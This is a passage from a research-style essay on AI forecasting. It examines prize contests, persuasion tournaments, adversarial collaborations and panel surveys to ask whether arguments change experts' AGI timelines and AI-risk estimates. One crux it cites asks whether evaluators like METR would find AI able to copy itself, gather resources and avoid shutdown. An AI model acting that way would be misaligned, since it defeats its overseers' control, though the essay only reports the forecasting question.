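Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. As a check, the forecasting company Good Judgment was to choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the most popular entries independently. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the large prizes and the fund had refused it, the entrant could still receive $200,000 or more.

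The contest never produced a result. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably never be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

The three reports behind Beckstead's forecast all came from Open Philanthropy, another large funder of work on AI risk, which then ran a smaller contest of its own. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of a catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were its own employees, and it kept their names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor their essays to a particular judge's beliefs.

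The judges worked at the same organisation and had access to the same research, but their forecasts for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. These figures happen to match the two thresholds at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for changing Beckstead's forecast, so the gap between the judges was already larger than the change required in either direction.

The contest drew 135 entries, and *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) listed six winners. One first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates that markets didn't expect AGI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope for an essay arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden, dangerous jump in AI's abilities. The other four winners also wrote about risk, so only the essay on interest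 rates was mainly about when AGI would arrive.

When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, the organiser replied that people shouldn't think the winning entries had moved the judges much. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their views, so the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were. Another reader had inferred from the list of winners that Open Philanthropy was growing less worried, and was upset about it.

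Under the rules, an essay could win without persuading anyone. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the decision and clarifying the underlying concepts for 33%. Open Philanthropy also said an essay could inform a judge by identifying a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question, even if nobody's forecast moved. The judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly, even though they rejected its conclusion. The six best entries were certain to win, whereas the Future Fund could have kept its largest prizes if no entry reached a threshold.

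An essay that persuaded the judges could still have left most of their forecasts nearly unchanged. Suppose they all assigned a likelihood ratio of 2/3 to an argument against early AGI. A judge who started at 45% would drop to 35%, while one who started at 10% would drop only to 7%. Judges who already knew the argument should not have changed their forecasts.

Several readers asked which judges had changed their minds and about what. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published the judges' forecasts after the contest, so the organiser's remark is the best evidence available. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize, larger than any essay received, for a tournament the institute had held the year before. Schukraft called it the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

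### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the tournament rewarded both accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked in teams, and the superforecasters and experts exchanged views with each other only in the later stages.

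Their final median forecasts on AI were:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 21% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old video game in 100 hours of play. The organisers used the opinion of Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligent AI, to settle whether AGI existed.

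In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that neither side persuaded the other much, even though each knew the other's views and had an incentive to change them. Participants suggested some practical reasons. The two groups had already been working for months when they met, and posting on the forum was optional at that stage. One participant thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject and had wanted to set up calls. Another suspected that being on a team made people more stubborn.

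About 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts also dropped out, and only 23 or 24 experts gave a date for advanced AI. If the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, as one reader of the results suggested, the expert forecasts may be higher than a fuller group would have given. Because half the experts left, a change in their median forecast could also come from the change in who was forecasting.

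The teams' written summaries show forecasters drawing on published analysis. One team noted that Cotra had recently moved her AGI date earlier, that the writer Holden Karnofsky gave a 50% chance by about 2060, and that the Metaculus date had moved 15 years earlier in a few months. It suggested deferring somewhat to people who had thought about the question for so long. But Karnofsky had based his numbers partly on Cotra's report and partly on Davidson's, and Metaculus users could read all three, so these sources were far from independent. Another team, however, cited an argument that Metaculus was too optimistic about technology, and a third warned against giving much weight to Yudkowsky.

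After the tournament, the organisers asked 78 of the superforecasters for the chance of AGI by 2070, using almost the same definition as the Future Fund. The median answer was 13%. Superforecasters had given a 21% chance by 2050 on the Bostrom question, so either the wording made a large difference or people thought less carefully without rewards or discussion. Given that 13% median, the Future Fund's jury might have started near the 10% threshold for 2043, far below Beckstead's forecast.

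Nobody can yet say who was right about 2100, but the Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 shorter-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both also underestimated AI progress. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025.

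The check gives neither side much reason to defer to the other. The experts came closer on the Olympiad, but the two sides were equally accurate overall, so the experts' higher forecasts for AI didn't reflect better judgement in general. Agreement wouldn't have made the Olympiad forecast accurate either, since any date between 2030 and 2035 was at least five years too late.

### Eight weeks of argument

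Some readers thought the tournament had failed to produce agreement because the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments about AI. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed.

The organisers chose eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to give a chance above 10%. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

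Participants talked on a forum and had a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks, during which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and could question outside specialists on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
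| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Raised their forecast | 5, plus 1 who was correcting a typo | 0 |
| Lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell, so it isn't clear that the sceptics as a group became more worried. The concerned group did become less worried, though the sceptics' arguments may not have been the cause. A footnote in Rosenberg and colleagues' report gives the reasons these six people offered.

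Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had come out in March, and regulators were starting to take an interest. Of the other three, one cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arose, another had moved some probability from an AI catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that fell short of one, and the last gave no reason. So at most two or three of the 22 participants were concerned people who lowered their forecasts because of something they had learned or worked out during the project.

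The largest change quoted in the footnote was a drop from 60% to 30%. The participant was more hopeful about a slowdown in AI research, partly because of "a public statement by most of the leading figures". That was probably the one-sentence statement of May 2023, in which hundreds of researchers and the heads of the main AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If so, a published warning about extinction made a reader think extinction less likely, because it suggested that people would act. From the numbers alone, the reader would have seemed to find the warning unconvincing.

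The project also shows why before-and-after forecasts need a comparison group. Without one, only the six explanations can help separate the effect of eight weeks of discussion from that of eight weeks of news, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

### From risk to dates

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether AI will destroy humanity, not when AGI will arrive. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration agreed on one part of the timing question. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

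They disagreed about almost everything after that. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected physical tasks and many edge cases to hold AI back. They also doubted that AI would want to kill everyone, or that it could. Someone can reject all the concerned group's arguments on these points and still expect AGI in 2030.

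In the tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed less about AGI than about extinction. The experts gave a 46% chance of AGI by 2050 and the superforecasters gave 21%, a difference of about a factor of 3 in odds. For extinction, they gave 3% and 0.38%, a difference of about a factor of 8. It should therefore take less evidence to get people to agree on AGI dates. These are final forecasts, however, so they don't show whether the gap narrowed during the tournament.

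A date forecast also has more room to move. A rational forecaster's expected movement, p(1 − p), is about 0.001 for the median sceptic at 0.1%, and 0.16, or 160 times as much, for Beckstead's 20% chance of AGI by 2043. Under the martingale rule, the sceptic also has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. So if the sceptic's forecast hardly changes over eight weeks, that isn't evidence of a closed mind.

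Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. When researchers asked members of the public for extinction risks as "1 in how many?" instead of as percentages, the answers fell by a factor of about a million. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member thought the tournament's participants would have been less sensitive to the wording, but nobody had tested this. A forecaster choosing between 20% and 45% for AGI by 2043 is working with more familiar probabilities.

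These differences suggest that analysis should move AGI dates more easily than forecasts of extinction. New AI systems also give frequent evidence about dates, while there may be little direct evidence about extinction until it is too late. But the sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning in general, and many essays about AGI rely on such reasoning. People who want to see a dangerous AI before they worry about extinction may also want to see a nearly general AI before they move their AGI date.

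### Why the two sides didn't agree

It is hard to blame the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration on ignorance of the other side's case. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and opponents' lists mostly matched those of the people who held the view. However, a reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out one of that group's own points, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also felt misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues say they have moderate evidence against ignorance as the explanation, and that real understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

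Different expectations about the next few years explain little more. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. Participants forecast the most promising ones, estimating the chance that each would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

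In one typical pair, a sceptic and a concerned person were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to the METR question would on average narrow the gap to 21.5 points, or by about 5%. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the sceptic would become more worried, and if it didn't, the concerned person would become less worried. Neither expected to move far. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be because they trust their peers to notice important evidence, or because they follow their peers' opinions.

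The two sides also had different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continent. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people start from the same probabilities, their forecasts must be equal once each knows the other's current forecast, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. People who start from different probabilities can hear all the same arguments and still disagree.

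A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because anyone predicting a break with the past has no historical examples to use. Another replied that this was probably true but didn't help the group's case. This second commenter argued that if a long argument fails to move clever people with good records, it probably isn't strong enough to overcome the usual doubts about long arguments. They also suspected bias, since people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right, while a superforecaster had little to lose by going from 0.1% to 2%.

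The argument from superforecasters' good records looks weaker now that the tournament's short-range forecasts have been checked, because superforecasters did no better than experts. But the tournament gives some support to the suspicion of bias. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, though not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. They may have been less careful with forecasts that nobody could prove wrong for decades, but we would expect the same pattern if AI is safe until it becomes very powerful and then becomes dangerous.

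The choice of participants probably explains much of why forecasts moved so little. The sceptics had already spent four months in a tournament full of arguments about AI and ended with forecasts below 1%. The organisers chose them because they disagreed with the concerned group, so anyone the tournament had persuaded was ineligible. Most of the concerned group worked on the subject and must have heard the standard objections many times. Such people should be the hardest to persuade, so the project is weak evidence of how a typical reader would respond on first reading the arguments.

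Opponents rarely convert each other on other subjects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, and 24% reported no change. The other 41% or so said it was complicated, often because each side had learned when its own theory held and when the other's did.

Finally, eight weeks is a short time compared with the 77 years the forecast covered. Someone at 25% should have a total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, of about 0.19 by the time they learn the answer. If evidence arrived evenly until 2100, each two-month period would contribute about 0.0004, equivalent to a change of 2 percentage points. The concerned group's median moved by 5. More movement would have been reasonable, because the organisers had tried to pack far more evidence than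 usual into those weeks, but the speed was not unusual. The disappointing part is that the two sides remained so far apart.

### Tests on newcomers and on randomly chosen readers

People who haven't heard the arguments before do seem to change their forecasts. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin then raised objections for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 gave their probability of an AI catastrophe before and after the event. Their average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

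| How much they had heard about AI risk | People | Raised their forecast | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern fits Bayes' rule, since an argument should change a person's forecast more if they haven't already taken it into account. The expert row reflects only two people lowering their forecasts, so it shows little more than that expert forecasts didn't rise.

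The newcomers' change doesn't look like simple catching up. Before the talk, people's forecasts had no clear relationship with how much they had heard about the subject, so the newcomers were already near the better-informed people's numbers. If they were only learning what the better-informed already knew, they should have stayed there, but they went past those numbers. Some of the rise might therefore fade once they have had time to hear objections, though nobody asked them again later. The newcomers also gained the most confidence, so they may not have felt any need to check what they had heard.

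The study also had no comparison group. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Because everyone heard the same speaker on the same evening, the 89 responses amount to a single test of one talk, and an unusually good or bad performance would have affected all of them.

Random assignment solves the first of these problems, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used it on people who work in AI. He recruited 111 experts, mostly academics, and gave each of them one of four short readings:

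- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger of AI that doesn't share human goals
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning mainly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which extrapolates recent AI progress to AGI within a few years
- a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, for comparison

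Participants rated nine statements on a five-point scale before and after reading. One was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", with AGI defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Beforehand, 42% agreed. Field found a slight shift towards concern about AI risk after the readings, but no statistically significant effect. The experts reacted to *Situational Awareness* much as they did to the magazine article.

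This is the closest thing here to a randomised test of whether an essay can move people's AGI dates, but it could have detected only a very large effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. Answers to the statement about AGI had a standard deviation of 1.31 points. If the four groups were equal in size and their later answers varied as much, the averages of two groups would have to differ by nearly 0.8 points on the five-point scale for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would be more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect a modest change. The statement also mixes a date with an attitude, so someone could move their date from 2060 to 2040 and still think AGI is too far away to worry about.

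The comments suggest that some experts weren't persuaded because they had met this kind of argument before and had an answer ready. One compared talk of fast growth in computing power to the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and another objected to extending a line on a graph into the future. The readings also took less than five minutes, so they were unlikely to change a considered opinion.

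Other randomised studies cover related topics but don't establish whether published analysis can move public AGI forecasts. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that warnings about existential risk did not make people less concerned about the problems AI is already causing. They measured concern, which can change without any change in a forecast. Fossett (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a randomised trial on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn. It was due to end in September 2026, and the researchers have kept the design private so that participants can't find out what it tests.

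Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would randomly assign forecasters to read an analysis of when AGI will arrive and then ask them for probabilities. It wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose people's forecasts of AGI by 2035 typically change by 15 points between two surveys for all sorts of reasons, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points. The number of people needed in each group is about:

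15.7 × 15² / 5² = 141

Some groups could read a case for early AGI and others a case for late AGI, with both cases written in a sound version and a version with a serious hidden error. If the flawed essays changed readers' forecasts as much as the sound ones, they would be responding more to the writing or the author's confidence than to the reasoning. A second survey a few months later would show how much of the change had lasted.

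## Following the same forecasters from one year to the next

Even without an experiment, researchers can find out whether people changed their minds by using a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. A group's average forecast can move because members revise their forecasts, because the forecasts are weighted differently, or because people join or leave. If a panel keeps the same members and weights them equally, only revisions can move the average, so the change in the average is the average of all the members' changes.

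At best, a survey that draws a new sample each year shows how opinion has changed across a whole field, and part of that change can come from turnover. If many young researchers who expect AGI soon enter the field, the survey will produce earlier dates even if none of the older researchers change their forecasts.

Panels also need fewer people. Suppose forecasts have a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between a person's first and second answers is r, and n people answer each time. The standard error of the change in the average is:

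with new samples: σ × √(2 / n)
with the same people: σ × √(2(1 − r) / n)

Suppose 200 people give their probability of AGI by 2035 in each of two rounds, with a standard deviation (σ) of 25 points and a correlation (r) of 0.8 between a person's first and second answers. The standard error of the change in the mean is 1.1 points if the same people answer both times and 2.5 points if each round uses a new sample. A survey with new samples would need 1,000 people in each round to be as precise as the 200-person panel.

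The main drawback is that people drop out, and those who stay may not be typical. Belonging to a panel can also change people, since someone who has to forecast AI progress every month will probably follow the news more closely than others in the same job.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers show how hard it can be to explain a shift in forecasts when the sample also changes. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the date was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, so many researchers had probably changed their minds.

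The 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 round, so at least 73% of them were new. AI Impacts also changed whom it invited. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at one of two machine learning conferences in 2021, while the 2023 round covered six publication venues. Comparing 2023 with 2024 has the same problem, because the 2024 round was smaller and at least 1,198 of the 2023 respondents did not return.

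The 69-year gap between the 2023 dates for every task and for every occupation is easier to interpret. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the gap can't come from a difference between the two groups. The date for occupations also moved, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 one. That is a shift of 48 years, compared with 13 for tasks. But the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations, a little over a third in both cases, so the jump wasn't specific to one question.

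*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers moved to 2047 in response to real progress or out of an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The habit alone can't explain the move, because people who always say "in 20 years" give a later date each year, and the 2016 round's date of 2061 was 45 years away. Researchers would have had to adopt the habit between 2022 and 2023, which would itself be a change of mind.

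Some of the difference between published dates comes from how analysts process the answers. Respondents give three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance within 15 years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a full distribution to each person's points and then combine the distributions, and that both steps involve judgement. The same answers from 2016 give 2061 if analysts average everyone's probabilities, and 2058 if they take the median of the numbers that describe each person's curve.

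### A date question asked twice

The 2058 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). In 2019, the researchers wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and asked them the same AGI question again, which the AI Impacts rounds described above did not do. They could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. They also surveyed a new group of conference authors.

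| Date with a 50% chance | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Full 2016 sample and new 2019 sample | 2058 | 2060 |
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 |

Judging by the new sample, forecasts had barely changed, but the panel's forecast became 14 years later. Time passing explains perhaps three of those years. The rest may be chance, since the change was not statistically significant with so few people in the panel.

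The two results may be less contradictory than they look. The 49 returning researchers answered the 2016 question, about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The new sample was asked about an easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier milestone should come earlier, so the new sample, which gave 2060 for it, might have given a later date for the original one. Their forecasts may therefore have moved in the same direction as the panel's, even though the headline figure stayed stable.

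Zhang and colleagues also found that AGI forecasts can depend strongly on who answers. In the new sample, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected a 49% shorter wait than those with undergraduate degrees from North America. For example, if people educated in Asia expected to wait 25 years on average and everyone else 50, raising the Asian-educated share of the sample from 15% to 30% would shorten the average wait by nearly four years.

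This kind of change occurred in the follow-up. Of the people who answered again, 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't answer again. That may be why the 49 people in the panel had given a later date in 2016 than the full sample, 2062 instead of 2058. Comparing all the 2016 respondents with the people who returned in 2019 would have shown a shift of 18 years, four of which would have come from people dropping out.

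### What the expert panel changed in nine months

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, is a much larger attempt to follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first continuous panel of AI experts. The panel began with 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and members can also win prizes for accuracy and for well-written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

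In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey, nine months earlier. Panellists forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, Level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each person divided 100% probability among the levels, and the institute calculated the average level they expected.

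| | First survey | Nine months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster figures come from 264 people who answered both times, so new members can't have caused the rise. To raise their average by 0.20, an expert would have to move 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from credit cards to electricity.

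About 74% of participants ended within one level of their first answer, but one level is wide enough to include large changes of mind. Someone who was at first certain that AI would matter as much as credit cards, and later certain that it would matter as much as electricity, would be counted in that 74%. Another 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. If those percentages refer to the 264, about 40 people rose and 29 fell, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the rise in the average must have come from smaller changes.

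There was good reason to expect a rise. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025, between the two rounds, and reports that AI had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks. In the 2026 round, the median expert thought that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before that round closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours.

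The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters started lower, so they may have had more to learn from the news. They could also have seen what the experts thought, since the institute publishes the panel's results, and Murphy and colleagues say that participants can compare their forecasts with other people's. Following the same people keeps newcomers from affecting the comparison, but panel members may still influence one another's forecasts.

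Dropouts may also have skewed the comparison. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and the comparison includes 264 people, about two-thirds of the number of experts and superforecasters who took part early on (399). If people who thought AI was overhyped lost interest and left, the remaining members might have been more inclined to raise their forecasts. People with ties to effective altruism also made up 28% of the early panel instead of the intended 14%, although adjusting for this hardly changed the group's forecasts.

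These are changes in expected impact by 2040, not in AGI dates. A person may expect a larger impact because they have moved their AGI date from 2045 to 2038, or because they think ordinary chatbots will spread faster than expected, even if their AGI date hasn't moved. The institute also asked for an AGI date in the same survey, and the experts' median was 2050, but it reports no earlier answer to compare with that. The 49 researchers from 2016 therefore remain the clearest case of people answering the same survey question about AGI dates twice.

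### What forecasters say persuaded them

LEAP members explain their forecasts in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. These explanations could show whether people respond to data, new products or essays. Murphy and colleagues use them to describe the reasons behind forecasts of fast and slow progress, but their overview is qualitative and doesn't measure how often a published analysis changed someone's mind.

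Participants' explanations in two related projects offer a few clues about what influences forecasts. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, discussed below, many people extended recent trends in benchmark scores or company revenue. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly worked from the annualised figures the survey had given them. In a METR study of automated AI research, one participant cited a report by Epoch AI, a research group, based on interviews with AI researchers. The participant used it to argue that a certain benchmark left out novelty and long-range planning, so a high score would mean less than it seemed. This published analysis affected how the participant read the data and made them less willing to change their forecast.

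Explanations like these are weak evidence of what changed a forecast. Surveys often supply background figures, which then appear in the answers. LEAP also rewards good explanations, so members have a reason to mention a benchmark rather than a podcast they vaguely remember. A better test would compare what the same person wrote in two waves. If a panellist's date moved and only the second explanation mentioned a new report, the report would at least be a plausible cause.

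### Three scenarios and an ambiguous question

It would be hard to track changes of mind with one of LEAP's early questions, even if the same people answered it again. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match.

A critic objected that the "slow" scenario was already very ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee in some homes. Yet Murphy and colleagues summarise it as a plateau at "close-to-current levels". Someone who expected almost no progress had no better option, and the critic worried that calling this scenario slow would encourage people to expect more progress. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to choose the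 best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

If a description raises everyone's answers by the same amount each time, the effect cancels out when researchers calculate the change. It won't cancel out if people start to interpret the description differently. As AI improves, a scenario that once seemed ambitious may start to look like the present, and people may choose a different label without changing their view of the future.

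Asking panellists to forecast a share of the panel creates a stranger problem, because a small change in belief can produce a large change in the answer. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 49% chance that progress will be so rapid that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 51% chance that nobody will. The average share they expect is 49%, but the median is 0%. If their probability of rapid progress rises by two points, the average becomes 51% and the median jumps to 100%. A panellist who reported the median would seem to have completely changed their mind. Panellists answering honestly could reasonably have reported either the average or the median.

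### Named forecasters from 2023 to 2026

Individuals who publish their own dates also leave a record of how their views change. FutureSearch charted forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. The forecasts came from 13 named people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself. The people include the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland.

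Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a new date moved earlier again.

FutureSearch chose people who had published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty. This makes changes visible, but it leaves out most famous people in AI and some cases where a forecaster's view didn't change. A forecaster who reconsidered in March 2026 and kept the same date may not have announced it, so "everyone who updated moved earlier" doesn't mean that everyone moved earlier.

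The definitions also varied. FutureSearch admits that its definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some people, and a person whose wording changed between forecasts could appear to have changed their mind. The Metaculus line has the added problem of coming from a crowd whose membership changes.

The shift to later dates in 2025 is also weaker evidence that forecasters changed their minds than the shift to earlier dates in 2026. Calendar drift could have moved a forecast from 2030 to 2031 during 2025 even if the forecaster had learned nothing. A move to an earlier date goes against this drift, so it needs some other cause.

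There is little reason to expect these eight people to move independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. If each had an independent, even chance of moving either way, all eight would move in the same direction only one time in 128. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027* together. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have later dates than most of the others, founded a company together. All eight also see the same new models within hours of release.

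The forecasters' shared movement therefore shows a common cause, which could be a new model, a persuasive essay or one another's forecasts. FutureSearch links the first change to ChatGPT, the second to a period dominated by Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI, and the third to Anthropic's progress. These explanations are plausible, but companies release products so often that it is easy to find a suitable one after the fact.

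We could learn more from the order in which people moved. If one forecaster published a new date and the rest followed over several weeks, imitation or persuasion would be more likely than if they all moved on the day of a test result. FutureSearch's chart can't show the order because it rounds the forecasts to four dates.

The reversals are some evidence that forecasters weren't ignoring a trend they could have predicted, as they might have been if everyone had moved earlier year after year. People responding to news they couldn't foresee might move earlier, later and then earlier again, though people who follow fashions can do the same. FutureSearch's author admitted to having a feeling about which way the next update would go, and recognised that this was a reason to update straight away.

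### Comparing AGI dates with short-range forecasts

If people believe their AGI forecasts, the dates they give should be related to the progress they expect over the next year. Someone who says AGI is two years away but expects little progress by December either has an unusual theory of AI progress or doesn't fully believe the forecast.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them recruited through its newsletter and social media, to forecast AI progress during 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These people tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected such machines later. They had therefore backed their AGI dates with riskier predictions that others could soon check.

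Forecasters who expected AGI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so the predictions didn't show which group was right.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human baseline scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
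| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Whether these results should move someone's AGI date depends on what that person had expected. The median forecaster was right about two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two, and expected only about half the revenue. Someone with those forecasts had little reason to push AGI further away. But people with early AGI dates had given higher benchmark forecasts, so the same results could have disappointed them, which might help explain the later AGI dates of 2025. For example, the review's author had thought 75% on FrontierMath a reasonable forecast, and the result was 40.7%. A survey therefore needs to record benchmark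 forecasts and AGI dates from the same people.

A mismatch doesn't prove that someone is insincere. Lifland and Erdil disagree about AGI largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks mean. Erdil can predict rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to take decades, because he thinks benchmarks leave out much of real work. The researchers surveyed in 2019 showed a similar split. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, whereas respondents in 2016 had said 2059, but their date for human-level AI was no earlier than the 2016 respondents' date.

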